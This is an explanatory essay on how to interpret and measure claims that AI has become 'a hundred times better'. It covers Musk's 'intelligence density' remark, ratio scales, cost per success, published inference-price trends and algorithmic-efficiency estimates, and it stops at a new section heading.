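# What "two orders of magnitude better" means for AI, and how to measure rates of AI improvement

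## What a claim of "100 times better" has to specify

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "two orders of magnitude better" means a hundred times better. Engineers, executives and forecasters apply such multiples to very different measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), including the price of an answer, the computation used to build a system, the amount of text it can take in, its test scores and the length of the jobs it can finish. Anyone can count and divide some of these quantities, but nobody can yet do that with intelligence, so "a hundred times more intelligent" has no definite meaning until the speaker explains what is being multiplied by a hundred.

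In a podcast interview released on January 6, 2026, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and the AI developer xAI, said that current AI models are "off by two orders of magnitude" from what is achievable in "intelligence density per gigabyte". The quotes come from the transcript of *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy* (2026), from Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. Another transcript, from The Singju Post (2026), mistakenly has "tours" in place of "two orders", but in both transcripts co-host Dave Blundin repeats the figure and Musk confirms it.

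Even during the conversation, it was not entirely clear what Musk was dividing by. Diamandis suggested "per gigawatt of energy", but the answer was the size of the model's file (the transcripts attribute that line to different speakers). Musk added that he was counting only algorithmic improvement on the "same computer". Because computers were also getting better and budgets bigger, he expected roughly a tenfold improvement every year for the foreseeable future. Fortune (2026) tidied the exchange into a quotation that omits the question about gigawatts.

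### A smaller file or a more capable one

The model file is mostly a long list of numbers called parameters. To train the model, the developer runs it on huge amounts of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The arithmetic consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the computation used to build the model, and inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. Researchers test how well the model works with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

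A model's file size depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one uses. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 500 billion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. Rounding them to 4 bits shrinks the file to 250 gigabytes without changing the number of parameters, though it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. So the factor of improvement can be different per gigabyte than per parameter.

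Musk's sentence can mean that a file one hundredth the size could do what today's file does. The 1,000-gigabyte model would shrink to 10 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop, and do as well on any test. Anyone with a benchmark and both files could check this. The sentence can also mean that a file of today's size could hold a hundred times the intelligence. Checking that requires a unit of intelligence and a measurement of today's model in that unit, and Musk gave neither. His other remarks don't settle which he meant. He mentioned a laptop, which suggests the smaller file, but he also said "same computer", which suggests getting more out of existing hardware.

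People easily confuse a gain in capability at a fixed size with a reduction in size at a fixed capability. TeslaMagz (2026), a Tesla news site, took Musk to mean a possible hundredfold jump in capability with the hardware, power draw and file size unchanged. As evidence it cited scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. It reported that Google's PaLM reached around 60 percent in 2022 with roughly 540 billion parameters, and that by 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini matched that score with about 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. If the figures are right, that is a striking reduction in size, but it doesn't show that Phi-3-mini was 142 times as intelligent as PaLM. Matching scores on one exam also don't show how the two models compare on other tasks.

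### Orders of magnitude and logarithms

The number of orders of magnitude between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, log₁₀(new ÷ old). A ratio of 100 is 2 orders of magnitude, a ratio of 1,000 is 3, and a doubling is about 0.3. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of the square root of ten, roughly 3.2. A file that shrinks to a hundredth of its size has decreased by two orders of magnitude.

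Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they make it easy to combine gains from separate sources. Musk combines separate gains when he goes from density to a yearly rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better algorithms bring a factor of 3 each year, better chips a factor of 2 and bigger budgets a factor of 1.7. The product is 10.2, or about 1 order of magnitude (0.48 + 0.30 + 0.23). This calculation is sound as long as every factor multiplies the same thing, such as the amount of useful computation. We can't combine a saving in gigabytes with an increase in dollars until someone shows how each affects a common output.

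A gap is also different from a rate. If algorithms are two orders of magnitude short of what is achievable, improving them by a factor of 3 a year would close the gap in a little over four years. After that, the whole tenfold yearly gain would have to come from chips and money. So a 100-fold gap doesn't support a forecast of tenfold yearly growth "for the foreseeable future" unless what is achievable also keeps improving.

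Percentages can add to the confusion. Musk described tenfold as a "thousand percent". Ten times the old value is 1,000 percent *of* it, but an increase of 900 percent. By the same arithmetic, "100 times better" is an increase of 9,900 percent and should not be confused with "100 percent better", which means only twice as good.

### Why "times better" needs a true zero

Taking the logarithm of a ratio makes sense only if the ratio is meaningful. Whether it is depends on the type of scale, and for many legitimate measures it isn't.

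An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that second came in ahead of third, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, so we can say how far apart two values are, but not how many times as large one is as the other. A ratio scale also has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity. "A hundred times as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as length, money or bytes.

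Temperature shows why ratios need a true zero. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, so Celsius is an interval scale. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. In kelvin they are 293.15 and 283.15, a ratio of about 1.04. Only the kelvin ratio has physical meaning, because the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, while Celsius starts at the freezing point of water.

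The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this distinction to AI by comparing benchmarks with tests that people take. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50 percent better. She did get 50 percent more marks, but a pupil who gets no marks seldom has no ability at all. The essay describes two links, one from the measurement to the thing it measures and another from that thing to what one cares about. The order is usually preserved even when both links are fairly loose, but ratios are preserved only when both are close to lawlike. Sometimes they are. For example, someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is, quibbles aside, about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

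Football is more typical, and probably closer to AI. The best players are ahead of the rest by orders of magnitude in championships or lifetime earnings, but Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder. None of these is the single correct ratio of footballing ability. Each is a valid ratio, but only for the thing it measures, such as running speed or trophies.

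The same goes for Musk's claim. If somebody defined a unit of intelligence, say tasks completed per hour on a particular list, "a hundred times the intelligence from the same file" would become a testable claim about that list. Another list might give a factor of 3. The smaller-file claim is much less demanding. Its factor is a ratio of bytes, which have a true zero, and it requires only an ordinal scale of intelligence, enough to judge that the small model does at least as well as the large one. Much of what people can confidently say about a factor of 100 in AI comes from holding performance at some level and taking the ratio of something countable.

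### Six things to state

For a claim of "100 times better" to be falsifiable, the speaker has to specify six things. Musk specified some of them in his remark.

1. The quantity and its unit. This might be gigabytes, dollars, FLOP or failures per thousand tasks. Musk had a unit for the size of the file and none for what the file can do.
2. What stays fixed. Musk fixed the computer. He left open whether the performance stays fixed while the file shrinks, or the other way round.
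3. The baseline, meaning the system and the date from which the counting starts. "What we're currently experiencing" could be the largest model at a leading laboratory or the best one that runs on a phone, and those two files can themselves differ a hundredfold.
4. The period. The gap of 100 came with no date. The factor of ten came with one, a year, but it covered algorithms, chips and budgets together.
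5. The test conditions: how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, how long it may work. These matter more than they seem to. The computation behind each token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters in use, so a model one hundredth the size that writes a hundred times as many tokens before it answers may save no inference compute at all.
6. The range of tasks. A hundredfold gain on one exam and a hundredfold gain on office work in general are claims of quite different boldness.

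An engineer who wants to run a model on her laptop and a manager who wants to stop checking the model's work might both say "AI will be a hundred times better at fixing software bugs by 2028". Here is what each could mean, with invented figures.

| | The engineer | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Size of the model file, in gigabytes | Bugs left unrepaired, per 1,000 |
| Held fixed | 700 of 1,000 bugs repaired | Price of $2 per bug |
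| Baseline | The best downloadable model of October 2026, at 500 gigabytes | The model the firm rents in October 2026, which leaves 300 unrepaired |
| Period | To October 2028 | To October 2028 |
| Test conditions | One attempt per bug, no internet | One hour per bug, with the firm's own tests at hand |
| Range of tasks | Public projects in the Python language | All of the firm's own code |

The engineer will be right if a 5-gigabyte file repairs 700 bugs in 1,000, although that model still fails three times in ten and the manager can't use it unsupervised. The manager will be right if a model at the same price, whatever its size, leaves only 3 bugs in 1,000 unrepaired. Neither outcome implies the other. The manager had to count failures because the rented model already repairs 700 bugs in every 1,000, and 100 times as many repairs would be 70,000, more than the number of bugs.

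### More output or less input

The engineer asked for the same output from less input (a smaller file), while the manager asked for a better output from the same input (two dollars). People tend to treat these as the same improvement, which is correct for machines whose output is proportional to their input. For example, if twice the fuel always takes a car twice as far, then a car that needs half the fuel for a given trip also goes twice as far on the same tank.

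AI performance is rarely proportional to its inputs. A 2026 review of capability metrics by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes two ways to compare performance. Both use a curve *s(x)*, the score an agent reaches when it spends an amount *x* of money, tokens or time. One can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix a score and compare the spending needed to reach it.

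Suppose a new model does with any budget *x* what the old one did with 100*x*. At every score the old model could reach, spending falls by a factor of 100. What happens to the score at a fixed budget depends on the shape of the curve:

- If score is proportional to spending, the score also rises by a factor of 100.
- If score grows with the square root of spending, it rises by a factor of 10.
- If score grows with the logarithm of spending, it rises by a fixed number of points, and there is no constant factor at all.

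According to METR, many researchers report that performance rises roughly logarithmically with the computation spent at the time of use. METR's review also cites older figures for AlphaCode, a program-writing system from DeepMind, which solved close to none of its problems on the first try, over 15 percent with 1,000 tries and over 30 percent with a million. If a successor needed only 1,000 tries to do what AlphaCode did with a million, its makers could correctly report either a thousandfold gain in efficiency or a doubling of the score at 1,000 tries, based on the same experiment. Readers would get very different ideas of how much had changed depending on which figure they saw.

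In that imaginary case, the whole curve shifts sideways on a logarithmic axis. Every score gets cheaper by the same factor, and METR points out that this factor would then be enough to describe the improvement. There is some reason to think that real models do not improve so uniformly. Newer models also reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any cost, so those scores have no old cost to divide by. METR quotes McFadyen and colleagues (2026), who concluded in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the gains between generations in their data came mainly from wider reach and greater reliability, and less from efficiency. If that holds generally, even a carefully measured cost ratio misses much of the progress.

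Musk's "density" is output divided by input, so it has the same problem. Density is a useful property of lead because it is the same for a lump of any size, but a model's score per gigabyte changes with its size. In another invented example, one model fills 1,000 gigabytes and scores 80 percent on a benchmark, while a second model from the same generation fills 8 gigabytes and scores 64 percent. The large model gets 0.08 points per gigabyte and the small one gets 8. That makes the small model 100 times denser, even though it is the worse model and the gain required no improvement in algorithms. To exclude gains like this, one has to compare the file sizes of models that reach the same score.

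## Cost: the price of reaching the same result

Fixed-capability cost is the cost of reaching a stated level of performance, such as 80 percent on a particular exam. Dollars, like bytes, have a true zero, so "a hundredth of the cost" has a definite meaning. Published estimates of how fast this cost falls range from less than a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 900. Much of that spread arises because researchers priced different things over different years. All the estimates cover the cost of running finished models and exclude the cost of training them.

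### A fixed score or a fixed budget

If *s(x)* is the score a model reaches when *x* is spent, its fixed-capability cost is the smallest *x* that reaches the target score. The improvement factor is the old model's fixed-capability cost divided by the new model's. This comparison suits a firm that needs 95 percent of its invoices read correctly. Someone with $50 to spend on fixing a bug would instead compare the scores that models reach on that budget.

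A single cost factor describes the whole improvement only if it is the same at every target. In these invented figures, that is true for model A but not for model B.

| Target score | Old model | Model A | Factor for A | Model B | Factor for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 | $0.01 | 100 | $0.50 | 2 |
| 60% | $10 | $0.10 | 100 | $1 | 10 |
| 80% | $200 | $2 | 100 | $2 | 100 |
| 95% | never | never | none | $20 | none |

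Both new models are 100 times cheaper at 80 percent. Model B's maker could truthfully quote a factor of 2, 10 or 100, but none of these would apply to a customer who needs 95 percent. Model A makes every result the old model could reach cheaper, but it can't reach any new ones.

### From tokens to tasks to successes

AI companies usually quote prices per million tokens and charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes. These prices are easy to look up, but buyers want finished work, so they care about the cost per task (one attempt) and even more about the cost per success (one correct result).

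The difference is largest for agents, systems that let a model use tools and work through a job over many turns. *The Harness Effect* (2026) calculates the cost of an agent's task by multiplying input and output tokens by their respective prices and adding up the results over all turns. Since the agent sends the whole transcript to the model on every turn, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 10 turns send 55,000 tokens in total and 20 turns send 210,000.

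Providers also discount repeated text that they have cached, often charging about a tenth of the list price. If 90 percent of the input comes from the cache at that rate, the average input token costs 19 percent of the list price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how much this makes shares of the bill differ from shares of tokens, using coding tasks and the list prices of a model called Kimi K3. At low thinking effort, cached input was 90 percent of the tokens but 27 percent of the bill, while output was under 4 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the bill. Halving the price of uncached input would have cut the bill by only about 10 percent.

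Cost per success is cost per task divided by the success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) named this ratio and defined it as the expected cost of a correct solution. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *R*, a buyer needs 1/*R* attempts on average, which cost *C*/*R* at *C* dollars per attempt.

Paying more per attempt can therefore lower the cost of getting a result. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* describes one bug where the agent, starting from the original bug report, succeeded 47 percent of the time at low thinking effort and 99 percent of the time at high effort. High effort costs less per success as long as a high-effort attempt costs less than about 2.1 times as much as a low-effort one.

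An invented example shows what can happen to a hundredfold price cut.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $0.10 | 100 times lower |
| Tokens per task | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 20 times higher |
| Cost per task | $1.00 | $0.20 | 5 times lower |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 1.6 times higher |
| Cost per success | $2.00 | $0.25 | 8 times lower |

In orders of magnitude, that is 2.0 − 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the buyer gets slightly less than one order of magnitude of improvement even though the seller can advertise two.

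Even the factor of 8 assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct result for free. If a person spends $5 of working time checking each attempt, the cost per success falls only from $12 to $6.50. The formula also assumes that failures are random. A model with a 50 percent success rate may always solve half the tasks and never solve the other half, so retrying the failed tasks would waste money.

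Models on sale on the same day can also differ in cost by a factor of more than 100. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) priced the same data work at list prices from October 6, 2026. A task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM, a ratio of 154. This ratio doesn't measure progress over time, and it is a saving at fixed capability only if both models did the work equally well. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models.

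### How fast the price of a token has fallen

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues combined token prices with scores on six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and people's preferences between chatbots. Whenever a model set a record on a benchmark, the researchers used its score as a threshold. In order of release, they kept each model that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before it. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices and used its slope to calculate the factor by which the price fell each year.

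The price of reaching one of their thresholds, GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, fell 312-fold in 21 months. They put that score at 33 percent. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent and cost $0.12.

The first and last prices imply a fall of about 26x a year. Epoch reports 40x for the same data because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the yearly fall ranged from 9x to 900x, with a median of 50x. When Epoch excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200x.

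Epoch warned that the fastest price falls were recent and might not last. Some also cover very little time. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell 33-fold in under eight months, from $6.00 in June 2024 to $0.18 in February 2025. Yearly rates in the hundreds come from projecting such a trend over a full year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall from January 2025 to July 2026. Its main index, which uses a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the effect of time, fell by about 40 percent a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores. A conventional price index, which tracks each product's own price, would have fallen by only 7 percent a year. It misses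 most of the improvement because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and tend to release a better one at a similar price.

Epoch followed the cheapest model at each threshold, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market and counts every listing, whether or not anyone buys it. This difference in method accounts for some of the gap. A similar index for 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025 fell about 7-fold a year unweighted and about 22-fold a year when Zhu weighted models by tokens used, though both estimates are very uncertain. The period probably matters too. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price in Zhu's data fell by only a factor of 1.6 a year.

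Zhu's result depends considerably on which months are included. The index's entire fall came in 2025, half of it in two months when cheap new models entered the data, and the index showed no clear movement from January to July 2026. Starting one month later lowers the yearly rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43 in natural logarithms. Adding August 2026 instead raises it to 0.73, the headline figure in the August version of *The Price of Intelligence*. In the November revision, Zhu ended the window in July because the August prices came from live web pages and the earlier ones from archived pages. Almost all the listings changed between July and August, so the apparent price drop reflected the change of source.

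Zhu's method also needs something close to an interval scale of capability, because its regression uses the distances between models. An ordinal scale is enough for Epoch's cost factor, which uses a threshold and so depends only on the order of models. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the yearly rate in one version of the index dropped from 0.89 to 0.38.

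Neither study shows what customers pay after discounts. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down 41 percent from $1.15 in March, according to the corporate-spending platform Ramp. But the share of usage going to the most advanced models also fell, from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September, so part of the saving may come from buying weaker models.

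### The price of the whole job

Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their price per token can be modest, but they use many more tokens per answer. When Epoch compared six of its price trends with the full cost of running the test, the two had fallen at similar rates. In the trend with the largest difference, running cost fell 200x a year and token price fell 400x.

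*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens the model used by the lowest market price at the time, then estimates how the logarithm of that cost changed over time at a given score. The main analysis excludes every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would ignore such a model.

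The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, was a factor of 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points. Its interval was 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with a rise in cost.

They suggest three reasons why they found slower price declines than Epoch did: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data skipped the early years, and they had far more models per benchmark. They also tried to separate technical progress from price competition by looking only at models that anyone may download and run. Sellers have little room to mark up the price of such models. The cost of reaching the same GPQA Diamond score with these models fell 4.6x a year. Dividing by about 1.4 to account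 for cheaper hardware leaves roughly 3x a year from better algorithms.

As in the invented case of model B, the factor depended on the score. The cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31x a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7x a year. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes about 16 months in the highest band and almost nine years in the lowest.

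More recent evidence on cost per task is mixed. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI had fallen 13x year over year. Zhu describes a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman that found the same rate. The study tracks the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and allows for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. In August, however, Zhu had claimed that the buyer's price per completed task had "stopped falling" because reasoning models used up the savings.

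The more cautious November revision concludes only that the data "do not establish a quality-adjusted decline". This is much weaker than showing that there was no decline. All twelve of its intervals for the per-task series include zero. The token counts come from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The series also include just 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so Zhu accepts that they can't test the 13x figure.

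At a steady yearly factor *r*, a hundredfold fall takes log 100 ÷ log *r* years. The estimates imply very different waits.

| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year | Time to a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median trend | Tokens, cheapest model at a fixed score | 50x | 1.2 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | Completed tasks | 13x | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | A whole test at a fixed score | 11.7x | 1.9 years |
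| Gundlach and colleagues, science | A whole test at a fixed score | 5.3x | 2.8 years |
| Zhu, main index | Tokens, across the market | 1.7x | 9 years |

### The rising price of the best result

The newest results are getting more expensive even as old ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. In their example, computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, so reaching the record score costs 10 times as much as before.

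An extreme case is from December 2024, when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. A hundredfold fall would mean reaching the same score for about $30 per task. For this to count as a fall at fixed capability, the later run would have to use the same version of the benchmark, the same set of puzzles and the same number of attempts. Both costs would also have to be of the same kind, either what a customer pays or an estimate of the developer's own expense. Even under matching conditions, the comparison would favour the later system, because people who run a model to set a record have little reason to economise, and some of the saving might have been available straight away.

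Record scores cost more and more to reach, so progress looks slower at a fixed budget. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. In mathematics and software, record scores rose only 14 and 12 percent faster, respectively, than cost-adjusted ones.

Researchers disagree about how much the rising cost matters. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that training models by trial and error mainly teaches them to make use of longer outputs, so users pay for the gains every time they run the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls fast, and that the evidence on this kind of training is thin. Both can be right, because costs will fall for a firm whose needs stay the same but may well rise for one that always wants the best model.

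### Tasks that had no price before

Cost factors leave out the tasks that only newer models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tasks add to progress, using experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute. The main experiment compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran on every task several times, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size so that few failures would come from running out of tokens. The paper also used existing data on hacking challenges, from a partly different set of models.

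This analysis splits the gains between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. Reach grew on all six benchmarks, most of all on research-level mathematics and the hacking challenges. Reliability grew on five. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on four, but there was no clear reduction on the mathematics benchmark or a set of expert-level questions.

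The token comparison might have been unfair to newer models, since they also solve harder tasks, which take more work. But the results were much the same when only tasks that every model could solve were included. The comparison counts tokens rather than dollars, so it leaves out any fall in the price of a token. The mathematics result is based on only 12 problems.

Cost per success reflects improvements in reliability. If a model goes from solving a task in two runs out of five to four out of five, and each attempt costs the same, its cost per success halves. The measure can't quantify improvements in reach, because a task with a success rate of zero has no finite cost per success to compare against.

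At best, a record of failures sets a lower limit on the improvement. Suppose the old model fails 1,000 times in a row at $1 per attempt. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 0.3 percent, so a success would cost more than about $333 on average. If the new model succeeds for $1, the improvement is more than about 333-fold. This limit depends on how many attempts the testers made, and 100 failures would have given a limit of only about 33-fold.

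Erol and colleagues fill in the missing price by including a human expert among the available workers. If an expert charges $500 for a task and the first capable model does it for $5, the task has become 100 times cheaper. The saving is real, but it comes from replacing a person with a machine, so it doesn't measure how much AI itself has improved. If no person could do the task either, there is still no old price.

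## Training efficiency and effective compute

The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance has been shrinking. Researchers usually measure it in FLOP instead of dollars so that cheaper chips don't affect the result. The gain in algorithmic efficiency is the compute an old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute a new method needs for the same performance. The main estimates of this gain range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. A 100x gain would take about ten years at 1.6x a year and just over one year at 60x.

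### 44 times less compute in seven years

An early measurement came from OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) worked out how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. To match it, a model had to reach 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which means that the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the pictures.

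Training compute is the FLOP per image multiplied by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per epoch, so it needed 44 times less compute. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, which is growth of about 1.7x a year. At that rate, a 100-fold improvement takes almost nine years.

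Small choices can change the result even in a measurement this clean. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its makers had stopped there, 0.3 percentage points below its final accuracy, the measured gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how far training adjusts the parameters at each step, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Erdil and Besiroglu, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), later estimated that the compute required for ImageNet halves every 9 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months.

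The cost of training a model can fall by a much larger factor than the compute required. Entrants in a contest called DawnBench cut the price of training a classifier to 92.9 percent accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in FLOP for the same accuracy. The dollar figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware.

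### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods 20 times as efficient as those of 2023. The effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount that 2023 methods would have needed for the same result.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This equals a 300,000-fold growth in compute multiplied by the 25-fold efficiency gain they measured for ShuffleNet v2, a small image classifier. Multiplying the two is valid only if the classifier's efficiency gain also applies to the largest experiments, which is a strong assumption.

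More recent estimates mostly have effective compute growing 10x a year or faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms to get about 10x, which it calls conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5x a year for the compute used in the largest training runs and 2x to 6x for efficiency, which multiply to 10x to 30x. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates more than 10x for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Its estimate rises to more than 30x when it includes improvements made after that stage, based on an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. At these rates, effective compute would grow a hundredfold in about 16 months to two years. Someone who forecasts that AI will be "100 times better" in two years may only be describing this trend.

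### Compute-equivalent gain

Efficiency compares the compute that two methods need at the same performance. One can also start with an improvement in performance and calculate how much compute it was worth. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a given improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

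1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance, *p*.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C* that also has the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the improvement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A common unit would help compare techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Benchmark scores alone don't show which technique helps more, because a 5-point gain on one benchmark may be harder to achieve than a 5-point gain on another.

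The third step is difficult because nobody is likely to train a model 20 times as large just for the comparison. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often used published results to set a lower limit on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times.

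| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (using tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought (reasoning in steps) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| Verifier (picks the best of 100 answers) | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times higher |
| InstructGPT (training on human feedback) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other language benchmarks, none on many | Unchanged |

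By this measure, InstructGPT was more than three orders of magnitude better at following instructions and no better at many other things. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, since extra training tends to help with almost everything. The verifier also requires a 200-fold increase in the compute used to run the model, which a measure based on training compute doesn't include.

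### How fast efficiency improves

The usual starting point is a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates include both much higher and much lower rates.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability *C* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

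*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which were chosen because each family has several sizes trained with the same recipe. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

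Because *k* is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the result a lot. Using *k* from the second LLaMA family alone (0.20) gives a rate of 4x a year, while using *k* from the LLaMA 3.1 family (0.12) gives 20x. Each family had only four models, and including the statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1x and 50x. Since 1x means no progress, the data barely rule that out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis covers 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope was 16x a year, and a mean weighted toward the levels the author trusted most was about 60x. For the following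 year, the author expected 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

Catching up to a level of capability is easier than reaching it first. A latecomer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers typically count only the small model's compute and leave out the teacher's. Distillation also does little for a developer at the frontier, who has no better model to learn from. A catch-up rate of 60x a year therefore doesn't mean that the effective compute of the best models grows by 60x a year on top of the growth from higher spending.

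Annualizing a difference measured over a short period can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year. Ho points out that the difference may have nothing to do with progress, because some laboratories have better methods than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by up to 61x in the compute they needed for a given capability, while the methods they all shared had improved by only 7.5x over the period studied.

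Ho's best guess, which includes training after the first stage, is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. He says his answer might change from day to day.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

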